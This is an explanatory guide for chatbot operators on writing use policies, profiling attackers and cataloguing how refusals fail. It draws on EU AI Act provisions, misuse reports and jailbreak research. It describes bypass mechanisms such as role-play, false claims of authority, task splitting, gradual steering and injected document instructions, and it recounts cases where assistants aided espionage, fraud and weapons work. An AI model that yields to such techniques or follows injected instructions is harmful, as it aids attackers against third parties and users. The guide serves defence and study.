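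An operator should add its own rules to the list. Anthropic classes identifying people from public sources as low-risk dual use, which makes sense if the harm in question is a cyberattack. But the user who asked the example service where a former colleague works, and then waited outside her office, was also identifying a person from public sources, so the operator needs a separate rule for requests like his.

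### Authorisation that a chatbot cannot check

A penetration tester's authorisation is usually a contract with the system's owner, but the chatbot sees only what the user provides. If typing "I have permission" were enough to get an answer, attackers would type it too. An uploaded letter of authorisation adds little, because the user could have just written it, possibly with the same chatbot. Unlike a human consultant, the chatbot can't phone the client to check.

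The problem extends beyond security work. A nurse may need to know which dose of a medicine is dangerous, and a locksmith may need to know how a particular lock fails. In both cases, the facts that would justify an answer are outside the conversation.

An operator can refuse such a request from everyone, answer everyone, or verify some users outside the conversation and mark their accounts. Verification takes money and staff, and the operator has to store and protect users' personal documents. The example service verifies nobody, so for each act the team has to choose between refusing everyone and answering everyone. Anthropic's comparison of what attackers and defenders gain is a good way to choose. Refusing exploit code will inconvenience honest testers, but they have other tools and a client who can vouch for them. Refusing to discuss dangerous doses would be harder to defend, because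 a worried parent may need the answer at once. The team might let the assistant give standard safety information but have it refuse to help harm a particular person.

Any condition in the policy should therefore concern something visible in the conversation or the account's records. The example service cannot apply "Users may request exploit code if they have authorisation", because it cannot see whether a user has authorisation. The policy could instead say "The assistant does not write exploit code for anyone, but explains published flaws and how to patch them", which a reviewer can apply from the log.

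### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own version of the use list. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. For the example service, that would be the operator, even though another company developed the model.

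The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition does not mention harm, so a child using a garden shop's assistant for homework would count as misuse. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. For a public chatbot, attempts to get past refusals are surely predictable.

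The duty to act on these definitions covers only high-risk AI systems, for which *Article 9* obliges providers to evaluate the risks that may emerge in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to the products. Recital 65 adds that the instructions for use should describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. It encourages providers to consider training a system further against misuse but does not require it. For an ordinary chatbot, the duty is the much lighter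 one of telling users that they are dealing with AI, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. A general-purpose assistant can therefore still be classified as high-risk if its operator does not write down those exclusions. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, but the operator of the example service can satisfy them with little effort by prohibiting the ranking of job applicants in its policy and keeping recruiters out of its advertisements.

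A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties under *Article 25*. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. On the outlet's reading, that company has changed the system's purpose and may have become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. A clear written exclusion spares the original provider from having to give the new one its technical documentation.

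Since 2 December 2026, providers of AI systems outside the high-risk class have also had to guard against one kind of foreseeable misuse. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can breach the bans without intending any such use if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. During the negotiations AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had argued that providers should not be liable for jailbreaks if they have appropriate safeguards and their systems do not explicitly facilitate such images. The final test partly matches that position because it takes safeguards into account. William Fry doubts that usage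 terms alone would be enough. The bans mainly affect tools for images, video and audio, so they would become relevant to the example service's operator as soon as it added image generation.

### How written rules go wrong

Some policies are too vague to test. A reviewer can't use a rule such as "do not use the service for harmful purposes" to decide the padlock case, or almost any other. The team can find such rules by having two reviewers independently apply the same rule to the same twenty conversations. If they disagree on more than a few, the rule needs rewriting. Under the Commission's draft, providers' limits on use should similarly be clear, concrete and coherent across all their materials.

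Some policies forbid topics when they should forbid acts. A rule against "malware" would block both an analyst taking a virus apart to protect her company, which Anthropic considers benign, and someone trying to improve the virus, which Anthropic prohibits. Topic rules also miss harmful requests that contain no alarming words. A fraudulent bank message can be a short, polite text about an account, which a filter for hacking terms would let through. A rule built on a verb ("write", "modify", "locate") and an object is usually easier to apply.

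The remaining difficulty is when to write the rules. A team that writes a rule after an embarrassing answer already knows what it wants to condemn, so the rule tends to fit that answer and little else. The team may also make the rule too broad because someone senior is angry. Fable 5's classifiers were in place from launch, but Anthropic published the detailed list only with the redeployment, so outsiders could not check reports of bypasses against it until then. Legislators can hurry too. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, complained that the EU had "rushed" its new bans and inserted them through the wrong process when the Act already contained a suitable one.

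A team will learn from incidents and should change its rules accordingly. It can date every rule and judge each answer by the rule in force when the chatbot gave it. Article 9 of the AI Act has a comparable safeguard, which requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics defined beforehand.

For the example service, the use list might begin with these invented entries.

| Request | Kind of use | Whose rule | What should happen |
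|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a clause in an uploaded tenancy agreement | Intended | Operator | Answer |
| Play a text adventure game for three hours | Unintended, harmless | None | Answer |
| Reveal the standing instructions | Unintended, harmless, as they contain no secrets | Operator | No safeguard; do not count as a bypass |
| Answer 40,000 scripted questions a day for a rival's product | Unintended, costly | Operator | Limit the account; no refusal needed |
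| Explain a published software flaw and how to patch it | Intended | Developer and operator | Answer |
| Write exploit code for a company's server, with a claim of permission | Prohibited, because nobody can check the claim | Developer | Refuse; offer help with patching |
| Write a message in a real bank's name that asks for log-in details | Prohibited | Developer | Refuse; offer to list the warning signs |
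| Work out where a private person will be and when | Prohibited | Operator | Refuse, even if every source is public |
| Rank job applicants from uploaded CVs | Prohibited, to stay outside the AI Act's high-risk class | Operator | Refuse; offer general advice on fair hiring |

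## Describing who will try to get past refusals

The example service's use list prohibits fraudulent messages in a bank's name, whoever asks for them. How hard someone will try to get one depends on who they are. A teenager who wants to impress a friend may give up after a few refusals, while a gang that makes its living from such messages may open a hundred accounts. A defence that stops the teenager may delay the gang by only an afternoon, so the team writes short descriptions of the likely attackers, called attacker profiles.

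### The fields of a profile

For a chatbot, eight fields are enough:

- **Aim.** Someone who wants a shocking screenshot stops at the first rude answer. Someone who wants working malware has to continue until the program runs.
- **Access.** The attacker may have a free account, a paid one, an API key (a password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense), or a copy of the model's parameters.
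- **Knowledge of the safeguards.** This includes which model the service rents and whether a classifier checks the answers.
- **Skill with language models.** The main question is whether the attacker can find a new wording or only copy one.
- **Skill in the harmful field.** A novice cannot tell a working answer from an invented one. An expert may need only one missing step.
- **Money.** It buys accounts and queries, or a bypass that someone else found.
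- **Patience.** Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives about five hours for a bypass on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.
- **Fear of being identified.** This determines whether a warning or a closed account will deter anyone.

The table fills in these fields for eight kinds of attacker. The entries are rough judgements, which a team should correct using its own logs.

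| Profile | Aim | Access and knowledge of safeguards | Skill with models / in the harmful field | Money and patience | Fear of being identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | To see whether it works | Free account; knows what a refusal looks like | Low / none needed | None; minutes | Slight |
| Hobbyist who publishes | Reputation | Accounts on several chatbots; notices every change | High / usually low | Little; weeks of evenings | Slight, behind a pseudonym |
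| Researcher | A finding to publish or report | API account; reads the papers | High / varies | A grant; months | Uses a real name and fears legal trouble |
| Petty abuser | To cheat or frighten someone | Free account; copies wordings from forums | Low / low | None; an hour | Moderate |
| Organised criminal | Money | Many accounts or stolen keys; learns by trial | Moderate / high | Some, often other people's; months | High |
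| Violent group | Attacks and weapons | Paid accounts through a VPN; has had training | Moderate / uneven | Some; months | High |
| State team | Intelligence or weapons | Whatever it needs, including its own models | High / high | Ample; years | High, though prosecution is unlikely |
| Automated attacker | Whatever its owner has set | Scripted accounts or an API; learns from each refusal | High / depends on the model | The price of queries; no limit of its own | None, but its owner may have some |

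### Recorded misuse in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and split the intrusion into small tasks that each looked routine.

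Ten months later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One Chinese-speaking team that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. A lone French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Anthropic concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates a sophisticated attacker. A team should therefore be careful when filling in the field for an attacker's skill in the harmful subject, since the AI model can now supply part of that skill.

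Stolen keys have a similar effect on the fields for money and fear, because the victim pays for the queries and the activity appears under the victim's name. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack others. The operator of the example service also has reason to worry, because a thief with the operator's key could send requests straight to the developer's model, without the operator's standing instructions or filters.

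The weapons cases in the same report show how patient users can get past safeguards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude why it had failed. In another case, a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic found his activity hard to identify because each request looked mundane.

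Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who posed on Telegram as an American patriot to defraud about 17,000 subscribers. He got past the refusals of Google's Gemini by falsely claiming professional authorisation, and the program saved this claim and reloaded it in every later session. Gemini then did the work of a small team, writing his posts, managing his servers and guessing at victims' passwords. The researchers counted 73 probably stolen API keys, 29 cracked administrator accounts, one infiltrated company and one victim whose cryptocurrency he took. His planned cryptocurrency scheme earned almost nothing.

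The other man, who calls himself Trim, sells his bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, researchers at Cato Networks saw him post six methods of getting past Claude's filters on a forum on 31 March. By 21 June he was selling a hacking tool with the bypasses built in. He had paid $4 for a grey-market Claude key. Google describes a similar service, Xanthorox, whose sellers claim to have their own model but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such services need no skill with language models, so a petty abuser with a little money can use bypasses that a more skilled criminal developed.

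The reports about Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, come from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, her interviewees said that Islamic State liaisons had taught commanders to get past safety filters and that both factions had set up AI units. Chow (2026) writes in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that foreign trainers supplied laptops with VPN and encryption software. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report, mentions paid subscriptions to several chatbots and a unit of 23 people.

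These details justify the table's entries for the violent group's access, money and fear. The group's skill in using the answers is less certain. The Decoder reports that one faction asked AI how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Juelich herself thinks AI may so far help such groups only with planning and troubleshooting.

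### What these records cannot show

A developer can report only the misuse it notices. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or some attackers may have got past both the safeguards and the investigators. Readers cannot tell from the report which explanation is right. The report is most likely to omit patient attackers whose requests all look harmless.

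Other evidence does not depend on a developer noticing misuse. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories hackers had accidentally left exposed online, and found that hackers of all skill levels got past guardrails easily. Trend Micro likewise found its fraudster because he had exposed his own files. These sources over-represent careless criminals. Juelich's interviews have a different bias, since they cover only people who left Boko Haram and agreed to talk.

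None of these sources gives the number of people who tried and failed, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also warns that claims about terrorists and AI often rest on imagined worst cases. A team can use the records to learn how attackers work and what they can afford, but not to estimate how many of its own million daily conversations are hostile.

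### The user at risk

Some safeguards protect the users themselves. Someone in a suicidal crisis may talk a chatbot past its refusal to discuss methods, and a child may get past an age limit by entering a false year of birth. Both cases fit the definition of a refusal bypass, but the eight fields describe these users badly. The person in crisis may have no skill and no plan, and may not realise that there is a safeguard. They can be more patient than a criminal, because they may return to the same conversation every night for weeks. A threat to report them, meant to deter attackers who fear being identified, may instead drive them away from help.

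The parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT suggested the fictional pretext their son used to get past its safeguards before his suicide. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to circumvent protective measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help. The mother of a fourteen-year-old in Florida sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish who is responsible when a vulnerable user gets past a safeguard.

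A team cannot base its plans on OpenAI's argument, whatever the courts decide about it. Terms of use may deter a fraudster who fears losing an account, but they will not deter someone who no longer expects to need one. The example service's team should therefore keep a separate page for users at risk, with its own tests and responses. The rule that closes an account after repeated bypass attempts should not apply to these users automatically, because it would end the conversation at the worst moment.

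### How research papers limit the attacker

Papers on bypasses describe attackers in much less detail. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's task formally. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt *P* that the model would normally refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to produce *T(P)*. The attack succeeds if a judge, often another language model, finds that the answer to *T(P)* fulfils the harmful intent of *P*.

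Black-box attackers see only the model's outputs, though they may practise on a different model. White-box attackers also have gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would affect the output. The black-box assumption fits almost every user of the example service. It doesn't fit an employee of the developer, and it would fit almost no one if the operator switched to a model whose parameters are public.

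Papers also differ in whether they let the attacker send one message or many. A test limited to one message leaves out the rocket builders in Yemen, who spread their work over many sessions, and the person in crisis who returns every night.

A fixed attacker sends prompts prepared in advance, while an adaptive one changes them in response to the defence. The fixed attacker is a fair model of a petty abuser who pastes a prompt from a forum and leaves if it fails, but not of anyone who reads the refusal and tries again. Natanzi and Tang therefore separate the ordinary prompt user from the "adaptive query adversary", who sends many queries and learns from the responses.

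Xu and colleagues further assume that the attacker cannot retrain the model or write the beginning of its answer (pre-filling). A visitor to a chatbot's website usually can't do either, but some APIs permit pre-filling, so the assumption may not hold for a criminal with a stolen API key. The Russian buyer may also fall outside the definition of success, because he may never have sent a prompt that a model would refuse, in which case there is no *P* to transform.

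### Limits on unnatural text and on computation

Some automated attacks add apparent gibberish to a request, while others produce fluent prose. The two kinds are hard to compare by success rate alone. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) propose judging all attacks under the same limit on unnatural text and reporting how much computation each one needs.

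They measure unnaturalness by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Their predictor simply counts pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a trillion tokens of existing text. If *C(a)* is the number of times token *a* occurs and *C(a, b)* the number of times *b* directly follows it, the estimated probability of *b* after *a* is

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a).

The researchers add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair they have never seen gets a small probability instead of zero. For a stretch of eight tokens, *w₁* to *w₈*, the perplexity is

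[1 / (P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(w₈ | w₇))]^(1/7).

If each token had a one-in-100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 100. An attack is within the limit if every eight-token stretch has a perplexity below 38,276, as 99.9 per cent of ordinary text does. This limit is lenient because it excludes only text that the pair counts predict worse than blind guessing would. The vocabulary, from the model Llama 2, has 32,000 tokens, so a blind guess at each token would give a perplexity of 32,000.

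Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to produce the attack, regardless of hardware. The attacker may send one message and must leave the standing instructions in place. The researchers allow the attacker to know the model's parameters so that their results show how safe a model is against a well-informed attacker.

The researchers tested five attacks on ten small open models with 300 harmful requests. The limit stopped the gibberish attacks almost completely until the researchers redesigned them to respect it. The strongest redesigned attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 89 per cent without the limit. An attack that used another language model to write fluent prompts succeeded 13 per cent of the time with or without the limit. On one model, the limit raised the computation typically needed for the strongest attack from 3.4 × 10¹⁶ to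 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A hobbyist could run that in about 17 minutes on a graphics card that performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. The models tested were far weaker than today's, but the results show that a defence can stop existing attacks and still fail against one designed to get around it.

The perplexity limit excludes attackers who send gibberish or encoded text. For the example service, this is justified only if the operator installs a perplexity filter, which would also block honest users. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, their filter rejected 69 per cent of those in Finnish, 52 per cent in Polish and 38 per cent in French, because its counts came mostly from English. It could likewise reject a tenant's honest question in Finnish. The filter rejected only 1 per cent of the Russian requests, so it would hardly have hindered the Telegram fraudster, who wrote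 to Gemini in Russian. It also doesn't hinder users who lie persuasively in any language it handles well.

A threat model that assumes a limit on attackers' computation leaves out those who do not pay for it. Much of the computation in an automated attack goes to running the target model. The operator pays for this on a free service, and the owner of a stolen API key pays when an attacker uses it. People who invent a pretext or copy one from a forum need almost no computation beforehand.

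### Three profiles for the example service

Three profiles are enough for a public assistant with free sign-up: the hobbyist who publishes, the petty abuser and the organised criminal. The team could write all eight, but it would then have to test against each one. The page for users at risk is in addition to these three profiles.

The threat model includes hobbyists because other people copy what they post. Hobbyists rarely want to hurt anyone, but the operator may first learn of a new wording that gets past refusals from one of their forum posts. To plan for them, the team needs a tester who is skilled, adaptive and familiar with other chatbots.

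The petty abuser, like the man who waited outside his former colleague's office, is the person most likely to use a known bypass wording against somebody. He has an hour to spend and no talent for finding bypasses himself, so the relevant test is whether known wordings still work when pasted in unchanged.

The organised criminal has the patience and the accounts to keep trying after the operator blocks a wording. He may also automate his attempts with scripts or another language model. A team using this profile needs to test across many sessions and accounts, and to include requests that each look harmless on their own.

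The operator can leave out the curious user because he tries the same wordings as the petty abuser and does less with the result. The researcher uses the hobbyist's methods but wants to report the finding, so she belongs in the response plan. The operator should make reporting easy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and that reward programmes usually require secrecy. Many people who find bypasses therefore publish them on X, and a researcher who does so has the same effect on the service as a hobbyist.

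Leaving out the violent group is the hardest choice to defend, because people could die if the group succeeds. But its methods, as Juelich's interviewees describe them, closely resemble the organised criminal's: paid accounts, concealed locations and bypasses learned from others. The group differs mainly in what it asks for, which the team can cover by including weapons and attack planning in the criminal's tests and rating those answers as more severe.

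A state team has more resources than the operator can match and can run its own models. The developer sees traffic from all its customers and has a better chance of spotting such a team, so the operator should agree with the developer in advance on whom to call. The criminal's profile covers the automated attacker for now, because the criminal also uses scripts. The automated attacker will need its own profile if the operator starts selling API access, because an attacker would no longer have to imitate a person at a keyboard. Anthropic describes one criminal who found a way into an AI company and then tried it on about thirty others in roughly four days.

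## Listing how refusals fail and what harm follows

Every entry in the example service's failure list needs two labels. One gives the harm, such as fraud, and the other gives the mechanism by which the refusal failed, such as disguised wording.

### Harm and mechanism as separate columns

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, builds its tests on this separation. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call the two dimensions orthogonal, because one mechanism can lead to any kind of harm and several mechanisms can lead to the same harm. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) had already classified bypasses separately by technique and by intended harm.

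A list of harms alone doesn't show which ways of getting past a refusal have been tested. Suppose the team lists "fraudulent bank message", and a tester obtains one by asking for it as part of a story. The team fixes that failure and ticks the entry. A user might still get the message by asking for it as a data file, but nobody tests this because the entry is already ticked. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with MLCommons' earlier work. Users of that work could not tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted, or whether a failure with one harm would recur with others.

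A list of mechanisms alone has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the harms. A team that ticks "role-play" after testing it only with requests for insults hasn't learned whether role-play can also get the chatbot to help with weapons.

A grid that pairs each of the six harms described below with each of the seven mechanisms has 42 cells, whereas two separate lists would have 13 entries. Some combinations are far-fetched, and the team need not test every cell, but an empty cell shows that nobody has examined that combination.

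MLCommons assigns every test prompt to exactly one mechanism so that different organisations count in the same way, and it excludes prompts in which no single mechanism dominates. An operator cannot exclude a real incident for that reason, so the example service need only count each incident under its main mechanism and note any others beside it. For the Telegram fraudster who used Gemini, the main mechanism would be the false claim of authority, with the program's stored copy of that claim noted beside it.

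### Seven families of mechanism

Researchers sort mechanisms in different ways. The MLCommons benchmark groups 17 mechanisms into four families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, including persuasion, obfuscation and "cognitive overload", and reports that GPT-5 detected bypass attempts better when its prompt included this classification. Xu and colleagues include a type for attacks in which another language model writes the prompt. This type describes how the attacker found the wording, which doesn't help an operator work out which part of the service should have stopped the attack.

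The families below are more useful to an operator because each points to a component.

| Family | What the attacker does | Component that would have to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | Gives the model a character or story in which the prohibited answer seems to belong; a template is a ready-made frame that fits many requests | The output classifier, because the answer is as usable outside the story as inside it |
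| Another format | Asks for the same content as program code, a form or a data table | The output classifier, if it can read that format |
| Disguised wording | Misspells, encodes, translates or paraphrases the request while keeping its meaning | The input classifier, after ordinary software has converted the text to a standard form |
| False purpose or authority | Claims a job, a permission or a good cause | The model, which should refuse with or without the claim |
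| Gradual steering | Approaches the request over many messages, each a small step from the last | A classifier that reads the whole conversation |
| Splitting the task | Asks for harmless-looking parts and assembles them elsewhere | A review of the account across sessions |
| Instructions in documents | Puts instructions in a file or web page that the model reads | The operator's server, which labels where each text came from, and the model, which should treat the text as material |

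In the first three families, the attacker changes the request but still needs a usable answer, so harm is often easier to detect in the answer than in the request. This advantage disappears if the answer is also encoded or in another language. The MLCommons evaluators therefore decode a response before they judge it, and an output classifier needs the same step.

An assistant may refuse a request and then grant it once the user claims to be a security tester. No component can check that claim, so the fault lies in the training or in a rule that made an exception for testers.

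Gradual steering defeats a classifier that scores each message separately, because every step can stay below the threshold for blocking. Having the classifier reread the whole conversation after each message solves this but takes much more computation. For a conversation of 30 equally long messages, the classifier reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30.

Splitting a request into parts is worse for the example service. A review of one account might reveal a pattern like that of the rocket builders in Yemen, but no component of the service would detect the whole request if a user asked for each part from a different free account. The team should write "none" in that cell so that somebody has to decide whether to accept the threat.

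A team that relies on outside benchmarks should check which of these families they include. The MLCommons benchmark tests only single messages. It leaves out gradual steering and instructions in documents, and its classification covers split requests only when all the parts arrive in one message.

### Why trained refusals fail

The best-known explanation of why refusals fail comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded, and proposed two causes.

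The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user might add an instruction about the form of the reply that is harmless in itself, which the model follows because training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun in that form, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so the model answers the harmful request. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing such instructions with neutral or opposite ones, and the prohibited answers disappeared.

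Their second cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers less than the model can do. A model learns from far more varied text in its initial training than in its safety training. It may learn to read an obscure encoding that appears in none of the safety examples, and so be able to follow requests in that encoding without having learned to refuse them.

The attacks that Wei and colleagues based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests they evaluated, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing.

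They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between goals comes from what training rewards, and a larger model may acquire more abilities that safety training misses. They also argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise an attacker can use a model ability that the safeguards lack. This warning applies to the example service, whose classifiers are smaller than its model, but it applies less to the output classifier, which doesn't need to understand an encoded question if the answer is in plain English.

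The two causes explain role-play and disguised wording well. They do not explain splitting, because the model is right to answer each part and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds lack of robustness as a third cause, and a category for attacks that mix several causes. Lack of robustness fits the attacks that add gibberish to a request.

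Later researchers looked for the refusal inside the model. They compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and search for a "direction", a pattern of numbers that distinguishes the two. If *h* is the list of activations for a new prompt and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, then the sum

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

measures how strongly the prompt activates that pattern. According to the summary in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers in 2024 identified one direction that controls refusal, and by 2025 others had found several independent ones.

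A request's harmfulness turned out to have a separate direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some bypasses weaken the refusal signal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks and found a different pattern in each while the model was reading the prompt:

- The "Do Anything Now" persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact.
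- PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request, did nearly the reverse. The harmfulness signal turned negative and the refusal signal rose, yet the model still complied.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

Both signals returned once the model was writing its answer, strongly for the first two attacks and moderately for CodeAttack, but by then it was too late to redirect the answer.

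These results suggest that three failures that look identical may need different repairs. They also suggest that a classifier reading the model's activations as it answers could still interrupt the answer, even though the model no longer refuses. In the example service, only the developer could add such a classifier, because the operator sees only text. Outside researchers can usually take these measurements only on models with public parameters, so the patterns may differ in the closed model that a service rents.

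### Harms worth anticipating

The MLCommons benchmark covers eleven categories of harm, from violent crime to defamation. Some text, such as hate and defamation, is harmful in itself, while other text, such as information about weapons, causes harm only if someone acts on it. For the example service, six harms are enough to start with.

**Help with weapons or cyberattacks** can injure many people who have never used the service. The answer's accuracy matters more here than for any other entry on the list, since instructions with one invented step may fail or may endanger whoever follows them. The entry should state what the answer would enable a person to do. The severity rating covers how much that adds to what other tools offer.

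**Fraud** becomes serious through volume. If one recipient in 2,000 gives away log-in details (an invented rate), a single fraudulent message will probably catch nobody, but 100,000 will catch about 50 people. A chatbot can also adapt the message to ten banks and answer everyone who writes back. A reviewer who judges only the wording of one message will underestimate this harm.

**Sexual abuse material** involving children has no lawful use, so refusals here block no legitimate requests. Maple and colleagues apply a standard that allows no exception for fiction in this category and no presumption of good intentions. The example service cannot produce images, but the entry should still cover sexual text about children and advice on approaching them. Testers could break the law by producing such material, so the team needs legal advice before it tests this entry.

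With **self-harm**, the obvious danger is information about methods. An answer without instructions can also do harm by treating suicide as a reasonable decision, and a classifier that detects only methods would miss it.

**Exposure of private data** can happen in two ways. The assistant can gather facts about someone from public pages, as it did for the man who waited outside his former colleague's office. Each fact may be easy to find, but combining them in one answer creates the danger. The service can also leak what a user has shared with it, such as a line from an uploaded contract.

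**Losses to the operator** include the cost of abusive traffic and of promises that the chatbot makes in the operator's name. The standard example of such a promise comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

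Moffatt asked the chatbot an honest question, without bypassing anything, and relied on its answer. His claim depended on that reliance being reasonable, so a customer who had manipulated the chatbot into promising a free flight would probably have lost. An operator can therefore face more legal risk from a chatbot's ordinary mistake than from a bypass.

The mechanism column needs an entry for "no bypass", because a chatbot can harm users who never try to get past a refusal. Maple and colleagues left specialised advice, such as medical and legal, out of their benchmark because their standard requires only a disclaimer there, and an attacker already disregards disclaimers. That is sensible for a test of bypasses, but a user who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on the assistant's advice is still harmed, so the team should record that possibility.

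With both columns filled in, part of the example service's list might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Harm | Mechanism | Component that has to detect it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent bank message | False purpose (staff training) | Model and output classifier | The recipients and the bank |
| Working malware | Splitting, with several accounts | None | Owners of the attacked computers |
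| Encouragement of suicide | Gradual steering over weeks | Classifier that reads whole conversations and earlier sessions | The user |
| A private person's whereabouts | No bypass; the request was plain | Output classifier, if the operator writes a rule for it | The person sought |
| Wrong statement about refunds | No bypass; an ordinary error | Operator's check of answers about its own terms | The user, then the operator |

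### When the chatbot can act

The example service can search the web but cannot send or change anything. Connecting a chatbot to e-mail, files or payments changes the list. Natanzi and Tang point out that a bypass yielding only prohibited text in a chatbot without tools can become a command to read, write, send or execute in a connected one. The attack may be worded the same way in both cases.

When a refusal fails, some steps that used to protect people disappear. For example, if the assistant can send e-mail, a fraudster no longer has to send a fake bank message from his own account. The message arrives from the operator's address, and the operator's reputation makes it more convincing.

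Timing also matters more when a model can use tools, because a classifier can withhold a finished answer before the user sees it but cannot recall an e-mail or a payment. The check has to come before the tool acts. Signals that return halfway through an answer, as they did in HARC's measurements, are useless if the model has already deleted the file.

Instructions hidden in documents also become more dangerous if the assistant has access to a mailbox, because a stranger's text may cause it to forward private messages. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

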